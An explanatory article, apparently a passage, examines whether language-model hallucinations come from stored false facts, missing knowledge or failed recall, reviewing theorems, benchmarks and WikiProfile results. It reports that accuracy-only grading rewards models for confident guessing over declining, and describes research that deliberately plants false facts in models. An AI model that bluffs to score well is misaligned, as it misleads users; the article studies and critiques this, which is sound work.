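# Are language model hallucinations stored false facts or generation habits, and what fixes them?

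## What is a hallucination, and what would it mean for one to be stored?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its answers to factual questions are fluent, but some are false. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination when it is false, or when the sources supplied to the model do not support it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) lists fabricated legal precedents, untrue claims in news articles and risks to patients in radiology among the consequences.

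*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question of which well-known band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The answer is Oasis. If a model answers The Smiths, at least three different faults could explain the error.

- **Stored falsehood.** The training text contained the false claim about The Smiths, the model learned it, and the model now recalls it just as it would recall a true fact.
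- **Missing knowledge.** The model never learned who played there. The question calls for a famous band, so the model produces one. This is a guess, an answer given on weak evidence.
- **Recall failure.** The model did learn the fact, and if someone asks where Oasis played their first gig it answers correctly. The question about the club comes at the fact from the other end and fails to bring it out.

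Calderon and colleagues examine missing knowledge and recall failure, and point out that an accuracy score alone does not show which one caused an error. A person reading the answer cannot tell either, but the remedies differ. A false association has to be corrected, missing knowledge requires either supplying the fact or having the model decline to answer, and a recall failure may need only a better question.

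### From weights to an answer

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses all the tokens so far to compute a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding procedure then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most probable tokens, and as it approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

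The weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine this calculation, and they stay fixed from one question to the next. A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can use from its weights alone, without documents or tools.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack dozens of similar layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of them that most later work uses. Each token position carries a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own result to it. This running sum is the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. At every layer, then:

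*new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output*

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into logits. Because each part only adds to the stream, a researcher can delete one part's contribution and see how this affects the answer.

Training sets the weights in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, and it gets most of its factual knowledge this way. Pretraining favours likely text, which is often true, but the sentences aren't labelled true or false. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on examples of good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

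### How a true fact comes out

The usual three-stage account of factual recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The researchers studied GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion, using about 1,200 factual queries for each that the model completed correctly. A typical query is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership the relation and Apple the attribute. The researchers then disabled parts of the calculation to find out which were necessary for the correct answer.

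The first step is subject enrichment, in which the early layers add related information to the vector at the subject's last token. When the researchers converted that vector into vocabulary scores partway through the model, the top tokens for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, close to half of the top fifty tokens were words found in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88% in GPT-2, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

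Next, the relation passes to the final position, where the answer appears. Blocking the final position's attention to the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in somewhat later layers lowered that probability by up to 60%.

In the last step, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the wanted attribute from the enriched subject. For 68% of queries to GPT-2, at least one attention layer's update at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token. This requires selection, because the same answer ranked about thousandth on average in the subject's own vector.

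The account is well supported, but almost a third of the queries showed no visible extraction by attention, and both models are tiny by present standards. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the blocking test on English and non-English prompts and again found that information about the subject and relation reaches the final position at particular depths, in layers 10 to 20. A fact also has no single location in the model. Feed-forward layers do most of the enrichment, but for 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked the subject to the attribute.

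*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some attention heads respond to the relation in a question and mostly ignore the subject. They raise the scores of many attributes of the right kind, which explains why plausible wrong answers rank near the top. Preliminary results suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models. Such heads would be enough to produce a guess. If enrichment brings up nothing useful about an obscure person, a question about their birthday can still push dates to the top.

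Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so applying their account to errors is an inference, but doing so makes the three explanations concrete. If the model has stored a falsehood, all the stages work, but the enriched subject contains the wrong attribute. If the knowledge is missing, enrichment supplies no suitable attribute, and the answer comes from general expectations about the relation. If recall fails, the right attribute is somewhere in the weights, but the question does not trigger the enrichment or extraction needed to retrieve it.

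### False about the world, or false to a document

"Hallucination" has covered several kinds of error. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers on summarization then applied it to anything the source document did not support, including true statements. It later came to mean falsehood in general. To show the resulting confusion, they give the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries may count that reply as a hallucination, while someone who studies general knowledge may not.

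The question of whether a hallucination is stored applies mainly to errors of general knowledge. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in literature (it was Jon Fosse) can draw only on its weights. A model that summarizes an article about missed earnings and reports that the company beat expectations had the correct information in its input, so its error is little evidence of whether the weights contain a false fact. Errors of this second kind are common even among capable models. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries by the better models it tested and found that 83% garbled the supplied text, while 17% brought in something from outside it.

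Errors of general knowledge also differ in how consistent they are. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D, even with identical instructions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report a purer case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, depending on how "03-07" is read), 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because he was born in the autumn.

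Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors that a model makes consistently because its training data were wrong. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use "confabulation" to mean almost the opposite, errors that no rephrasing corrects. Farquhar's sense is more useful for telling a guess from a belief. Kim and colleagues also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, so error rates from different papers often measure different things.

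### What each explanation predicts

A hallucination should count as stored only if the weights link a particular subject to a particular false attribute, and the model uses that link as it uses a true one. Without this restriction, every hallucination would count as stored, because the weights produce everything a model writes, including habits such as naming a famous band when a question asks for a band.

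In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately planted false facts in a model, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, and tested whether the model treated them as knowledge. They checked whether the falsehood affected related tasks (writing code for a smart oven, estimating a bakery's maintenance budget), whether it survived argument and self-criticism, and whether the model's internal activity on it resembled its activity on true statements. A model that only repeats "450°F" when someone asks about cakes would fail most of these tests.

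Put together with work on training text and rephrasing, these criteria give each explanation a different set of predictions.

| Test | Stored falsehood | Missing knowledge and a guess | Recall failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the falsehood trace back to training text? | Yes, the text makes the false claim | No; the true claim is absent or rare as well | The text makes the true claim |
| Does it survive rephrasing? | Yes, the same false answer returns | The answer often changes but stays wrong | Some wordings bring the right answer |
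| Does the model use it in further inferences? | Yes, related answers fit the falsehood | No, except where it has already committed itself in the conversation | Related answers tend to fit the truth |
| Does it disappear when the model gets hints that do not contain the answer? | Rarely | The guess may change; a right answer is luck or inference | Often |
| Does it yield to a local change of weights? | Yes, replacing one association should correct it | An edit can add this fact, but the next gap brings another guess | An edit may help, though the fact was already there |

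These are tendencies, and some of the tests are harder to run than the table suggests. For example, finding a hallucinated name in training text doesn't show that the model stored a false fact. Ravichander and colleagues searched large text collections for the nonexistent software packages that models try to import, and found up to 72% of the names there. Many of the names were legitimate in their original context: a file local to somebody's project, an outdated package, or a function inside another package. The models had picked up real strings and used them out of place. Results differed for other subjects. When models got US senators' education wrong, the right information was often in the text, and when they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely appeared in the same document. The training data of most of the models was also undisclosed,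 so the researchers had to search public collections instead.

Changing the prompt separates the explanations better. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) first separated the questions a model answered correctly on all six attempts from those it never answered correctly, then changed the prompt, sometimes very slightly. A Mistral model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean put it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for entirely factual answers. Across three models and four kinds of prompt, the models missed between 4% and 24% of the questions they had always answered correctly. Adding another instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of those errors, depending on the model and the prompt, but never more than about 3% of the errors on questions the model had always missed.

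One correct answer to a rephrased question shows that the model can reach the fact, but repeated wrong answers don't show that it can't, because another wording may work. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of uncorrectable errors as an upper limit on the knowledge a model cannot reach. Finding out whether the weights hold a fact at all takes a separate test, such as giving the model the original passage up to the missing name. Changing a fact by editing a layer's weights is also weaker evidence that the fact is stored there than it seems, since Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing can change a fact even in layers other than those where it appears to be stored.

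### Why repetition proves little

Under greedy decoding, a model can give the same false answer every time without having stored it, so repeating the question is not a useful test for storage. For example, a model might spread its probability for an obscure person's birthday across the whole year, with 3% on 1 January and less on every other date. Greedy decoding will return 1 January every time, even though the model has almost no evidence for it.

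Sampling is better, but only somewhat. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if fifteen sampled answers all match the greedy one in meaning. The paper sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the ratio between two candidates' probabilities. If a one-token answer has a probability of 80% and its only alternative has 20%, the first rises to about 94%, and all fifteen samples will agree about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, they would agree less than 4% of the time.

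Some of these errors may still be stored falsehoods. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from supervised training as possible causes, but do not settle the question. One of their results makes shared misconceptions look unlikely as the main cause. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A misconception common on the web should lead both models to the same error, although the overlap may also be low because the larger model knows more of the answers.

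Even when a model gives a wrong answer with certainty and repeats it across prompts, that doesn't prove it has stored a false fact. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that models gave some wrong answers with high certainty, and more consistently across prompts than their other errors, to questions they could answer correctly in another setting. Agreement between different models doesn't prove it either. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), a model made up a concept and wrote a four-option question about it. Thirteen models picked the intended answer 54% of the time on average, compared with 25% by chance, although none of them could have stored a fact about the made-up concept.

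## Why would a model guess rather than say it does not know?

The model gave three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, although it was allowed to decline and "I don't know" would not have been false. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes such guesses likely even when every sentence in the training text is true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. They prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem, but support the claim about tests with an argument about incentives.

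### Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one

The theorem links two tasks: producing statements, and judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that judges badly must also produce errors.

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible texts, each either valid or an error. Admissions of ignorance count as valid. They assume that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model. A base model, which has only been pretrained, assigns each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors.

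They then set up a test of judgment. Half the items are valid texts from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked at random. Any base model can act as the judge. It accepts an item if it gives that item a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The result is:

*error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ*

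δ measures calibration at that one threshold. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it accepts and the share of real text it accepts.

The proof deals separately with wrongly accepted errors and wrongly rejected valid texts. If there are a million possible errors, each makes up one two-millionth of the test, but an accepted error has more than a millionth of the model's probability, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misjudgment rate. Now suppose that 30% of real text falls below the threshold. The judge wrongly rejects all of it, which is 15% of the test. If δ is small, the model also produces below-threshold text about 30% of the time. Nearly all of that text consists of errors, because there are few valid texts and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability.

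The bound is useful only when errors far outnumber valid texts and δ is small. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid responses to errors is about 0.5%. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the accepted texts had too much or too little probability in total, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant would lower the training loss. After pretraining, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

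If a person's birthday never appeared in training and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets every valid item wrong, and valid items make up half the test. With δ at zero, the bound puts the error rate at 99.5% or more, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%. Spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns, so a model can judge the spelling of sentences it has never seen, and base models rarely misspell.

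### Counting the facts that appear once

To turn this into an error rate for a whole class of facts, we need to know how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared in training. For problems like this, Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next draw is something new as the share of previous draws whose result appeared exactly once. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

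Suppose 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday. This share estimates how often a new birthday question, drawn in the same way, will be about someone whose birthday the model never saw. The model can only guess at that 20% or so of questions, and one guess in 365 will be right. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. These errors need not include the birthdays mentioned once, since the model may have memorised all of them.

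The full theorem subtracts three terms from the 20%: 2/364, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples but below 8% for one million, so 20% is a good approximation only for very large datasets. The theorem also shows that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about 20%, again apart from a sampling term, so one-off facts need not cause more errors than this.

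Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for such text. A model that imitates text will decline to answer about as often as people do in writing, and people rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, supported this relationship with simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in a straight line with the singleton rate. They also deliberately made models less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. This fits the bound, which allows fewer errors when δ is larger.

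This argument applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from patterns in the data. It has little bearing on capital cities, which appear many times in the data and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't predict a notorious kind of hallucination, invented references to books and articles. In an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) observed that models often invent references even though real ones seldom appear only once in the data. The later explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Such errors may come from failed recall or limited memory rather than from facts missing from the data.

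The theorem shows that a model can hallucinate even if its training text contains no false statements, but not that most hallucinations arise this way. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from the training text as a separate cause.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

A model that always writes "I don't know" never errs. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated. It puts all its probability on a response that is rare in real text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound doesn't require any errors. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise declines would also avoid errors and be somewhat useful. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

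Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that hallucination is inevitable for every model that a computer can run. For any list of models, they construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. But their proof counts any answer other than the designated one as a hallucination, even "I don't know", so it shows that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that every model must state falsehoods.

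Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model which assigns any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone will not prevent this. Their proof assumes that true statements are rare among possible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for phone numbers, but not for statements that can be inferred from the training data. For example, a model trained on text stating that Lyon is in France and that France is in Europe has good grounds to infer that Lyon is in Europe. A model can therefore produce statements that are both new and true, but only where what it has learned supports them.

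### What older models did when they ran out of facts

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested four families of open models (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3) on lists that called for more items than exist. One prompt called for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. The researchers marked each item in the answers as correct, repeated or invented.

Small models mostly repeated themselves. Larger ones gave more correct answers, but also invented answers instead of repeating them. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights also mainly repeated facts after 2 to 4 billion tokens of training, then produced both more correct and more invented ones as training continued. Models tuned to follow instructions generally repeated less and invented more than their base versions, although Llama 3 70B often stopped early or changed the subject.

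Within a single answer, the order was reversed. Models usually gave correct items first, then invented ones, and then repeated themselves. In longer prose, the shift to repetition was gradual, with models rewording earlier sentences before copying them exactly. Raising the sampling temperature reduced repetition but led to more invention and fewer correct items.

The clearest evidence of guessing came from questions about people who don't exist, such as a request for manga drawn by a fictitious Haru Tanemura. No training text could have supplied false titles for Tanemura's work, yet the Pythia models never declined to answer. The share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones. A plausible new title continues a list of titles better than a repeated one does, and larger models are better at producing one.

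Asking for 25 items pushes a model to invent, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed the number. Across the Pythia family, repetitions per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as the models got larger, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them invent more. The researchers gave base models examples of lists that ended when the facts ran out, which helped the Llama models in particular to stop.

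Ivgi and colleagues concluded that such behaviour was unavoidable in the models of the time. Later models have made that conclusion out of date. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported that OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

### How grading favours a guess

Models can learn to decline, but most tests reward guessing because they give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Guessing someone's birthday therefore scores better on average than saying "I don't know", even though the guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but its instructions could still put "I don't know" at 3 or 4, below a fair answer with factual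 errors at 5 or 6.

In the same SimpleQA results, a leaderboard that reports accuracy alone would put OpenAI's older o4-mini ahead of the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The older model got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer one got 22% right and only 26% wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose charging for errors. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*, such as 75%. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

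*p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)*

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. If wrong answers had no penalty, it would average +0.6 and should answer.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add the idea of stating the penalty in each question, because the right confidence threshold for answering depends on the stakes, and a model can't otherwise determine it. They also want these penalties in the main tests rather than in separate hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

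Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how the choice of scoring affects a simple remedy for hallucination. Four models answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. The table gives average scores without and with this check when the models were not told how they would be scored.

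| Model | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's score once errors had a price. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions did state the scoring, the check helped at every penalty. (With no penalty, it chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.)

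Stating the penalty made the models decline more questions, but still too few. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Another result from the same work bears on whether errors are stored. In the ordinary test, GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions, got 16% right and got 21% wrong. When the instructions said that only right answers counted and that it should guess, it declined under 2%, got 22% right and got 77% wrong. Only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so in the ordinary test the model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. The weights were the same both times, so for more than half the questions, whether the model hallucinated depended on the instructions.

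The incentive argument is still less secure than the theorem. The experiment measured which scoring rules would favour a remedy. It did not test whether models trained under different rules hallucinate less, though developers can also use such rules as training rewards. Whether leaderboards sustain hallucination depends on how much developers use the scores to choose data and methods. This influence is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. Kalai and colleagues also accept that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that declines well under stated rules must still judge the stakes in ordinary use.

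### Limited memory produces confident errors

Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a model with limited memory would still accept some false claims even if grading were perfect, the model had seen every true fact, and it could reject any claim it didn't recognise.

They treat the problem as a recognition task. A tiny, random fraction of a vast set of plausible claims are facts. Training stores some information about the facts, and the model must then give any claim a confidence between 0 and 1. The theorem gives the minimum memory needed to achieve a chosen level of error. This minimum, per fact, equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the confidence scores of facts and those of false claims. The more the two sets of scores overlap, the less memory the task needs.

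Under the usual training loss, there is only one best way to use the memory. Every fact gets the same high confidence. Most false claims get zero, but a fraction *q* get exactly the same high confidence as the facts, and:

*bits of memory per fact = log₂(1/q)*

One can think of the model as keeping a short fingerprint of each fact and accepting any claim that matches one. Every fact matches, and so do some false claims, by accident. With 10 bits per fact, 1 in 1,024 false claims matches. If the claims are 13-digit numbers, of which 10,000 are real, the model would accept almost 10 billion false ones.

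The efficient way to save memory is to remember all the facts imprecisely rather than forget some of them. Cutting the fingerprints from 10 bits to 9 saves a tenth of the memory and raises accidental matches to 1 in 512, which hardly changes the average loss on false claims. Forgetting a tenth of the facts saves as much memory, but the training loss heavily penalises low confidence in a true claim.

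A confidence threshold can't remove these errors without rejecting every fact as well, because the errors and the facts have the same score. Guo and Li also cover systems that answer only yes or no, however they reach the answer. With a fixed memory, such a system can accept fewer false claims only by rejecting more true ones. To accept no false claims, it would have to reject everything or have unlimited memory.

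Experiments came fairly close to the theory. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise a list of 15,145 random strings of letters. The models gave some unlisted strings the same high confidence as listed ones, and their scores implied about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the error levels they reached. Putting more weight on recognising listed strings made the models accept more unlisted ones. In twelve fine-tuning runs on a model with 2 billion weights, using made-up identification numbers and real book numbers, the results were 14% to 22% above the minimum.

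The theorem applies to recognizing random facts, whereas a chatbot has to produce answers. Large models have far more memory than these small transformers, though they also need some of it for general skills. The argument about thresholds covers only methods that rely on the confidence score alone, so a method that uses other information might still identify the errors.

Even so, the result makes it harder to separate stored falsehoods from guesses. An accidental match has no source in the training text, which is a reason not to call it a learned falsehood. But the model would state it with full confidence and might well repeat it each time someone asks, as it would a learned falsehood. This could explain some of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found, and why different models seldom shared them, since accidental matches would differ from model to model.

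### Is calibration the real problem?

Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination mainly as a failure to decline when confidence is low. Liu and colleagues object that the deeper fault is an inaccurate picture of the world. They imagine a model that operates a web page but whose internal picture of the page leaves out the "Submit" button. If the model is well calibrated, it reports that it isn't sure how to finish the task, which avoids a false statement but leaves the form unsent.

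The objection is right about usefulness, but calibration may still reduce hallucination. Liu and colleagues accept that a model with a poor picture of the world can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, and that one with an excellent picture can still hallucinate if it is overconfident when it sees only part of a situation. Kalai and colleagues also separate knowledge from calibration. In their example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

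The two views differ most over errors the model makes with high confidence. If the model learned a falsehood from its training text and gives it a probability of 95%, the scoring rule favors answering at a threshold of either 75% or 90%. If the model is well calibrated, only about one in twenty of its answers at that confidence will be wrong, but calibration does not show that this is one of them. Correcting the error requires changing what the model has learned or providing a source that contradicts it.

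## Does a model hold the right answer when it gives a wrong one?

We can't tell from the theory of guessing how many real errors concern facts that a model never learned. To find out, Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile and ran it on 13 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.

### How WikiProfile works

WikiProfile contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each. One fact is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. Two of the questions test whether the model has encoded the fact, meaning stored it in its weights. In one, the model continues the article's text from just before the name ("along with bassist"). In the other, the same text is followed by a question asking for the name. A model that passes either test counts as having encoded the fact, because a model that can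 reproduce a fact in the context where the fact probably first appeared in training must have stored it.

Four more questions, asked without the passage, test whether the model knows the fact. Two direct questions name the band and ask for the bassist, once in the article's wording and once in everyday wording. Two reversed questions ask which band Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. The model answers each question eight times and passes it if more than half of its answers are right, leaving aside refusals and partly correct answers. It has to pass all four to count as knowing the fact. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

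The researchers asked the questions both with and without thinking, which is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. They turned thinking off for the encoding tests because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had never learned. They used the results to assign each fact to one of five profiles.

| Profile | Completes the passage? | Answers all four questions? |
|---|---|---|
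| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking |
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking |

Suppose a model can complete an article's sentence about where Oasis first played, but answers The Smiths when asked which band made its debut at the Boardwalk. If it reaches Oasis after thinking about the band's early days in Manchester, its profile is recall with thinking. If it still answers The Smiths after thinking, it has a recall failure. A model that answers every question correctly straight away has direct recall. One that can't complete the sentence and misses the questions has an encoding failure. If a model can't complete the sentence but works out the answer because Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new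 bands played, its profile is inference without encoding.

### Encoded but out of reach

The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
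| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, while the later GPT-5.2 encoded 92%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded but could not recall 26% of the facts, and for GPT-5 the figure was 34%. Thinking let both models recall more than half of these facts. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered between 40% and 65% of such facts.

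Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the bottleneck, and that making a model larger adds encoded facts without necessarily improving recall. Their own figures count against the second conclusion, since direct recall rose from 6% of encoded facts in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 47% in the largest. Recall failures also rose, from 13% to 32% of all facts, but a model can fail to recall only facts it has encoded, and the largest model had encoded more.

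Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of rare facts, those from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and 99.5% of popular facts, those from the most visited fifth. But it directly recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with the rare facts and cut this gap from 21 points to about 12. Errors about obscure subjects therefore don't always come from missing knowledge, though page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text.

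### Reversed questions

Reversed questions were also harder. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails when a question starts from B and asks for A. GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 83% of the facts it had encoded, but reversed questions about only 74%. When the questions were multiple-choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

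Another explanation is that when Oasis and The Smiths are both listed as options, the model can check each one in the direction it learned, by recalling where that band first played, so it doesn't need a link from the club to the band. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that the two links are separate. On four reversal tests, models succeeded only if training had explicitly required them to predict the item that the reversed question asks for, and their internal activity was consistent with a separate entry for each direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that training on both orders nearly removed the gap, and that models that failed at reversal still understood what an inverse relation was.

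Some failures on reversed questions may therefore come from missing knowledge, with the model holding the link from band to club but not from club to band. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. This fits either explanation, because a model that thinks can list possible bands and check where each started.

### Does the passage give the answer away?

The encoding test also has a weakness, because the passage may help a model guess. The article on Love and Money gives the city, the year and the names of three other founders before it mentions the bassist. A capable model might infer the right answer from such clues without ever having read it.

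Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a language model to select facts that were hard to guess from the preceding text. They also repeated the analysis requiring every graded answer to be right, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but a model that can infer an answer from the passage could get it right every time. Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the passages, so the answers are not obvious, though larger models are also better at inference. Testing models on passages about events after their training ended would show how often they can infer the answer, but WikiProfile does not include this test.

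Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly, with a much smaller clue, in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them finish it. Depending on the model, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. But a first token can also help someone guess an answer they don't know. A person told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with P may well say Paris.

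To separate knowledge from such help, the researchers gave four of the models both the correct start and a wrong one. The wrong start came from another question with the same type of answer, and the model had given the two starts similar probabilities. The test used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely choices. Either start usually changed the answer, but the models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. If a model either recognized the correct start or picked at random, it recognized the start in only a fifth to a third of cases. So a clue does bring out knowledge that the model already has, but a correct answer after a clue is weak evidence that the model knew that particular fact.

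### Wikipedia facts and the four-question rule

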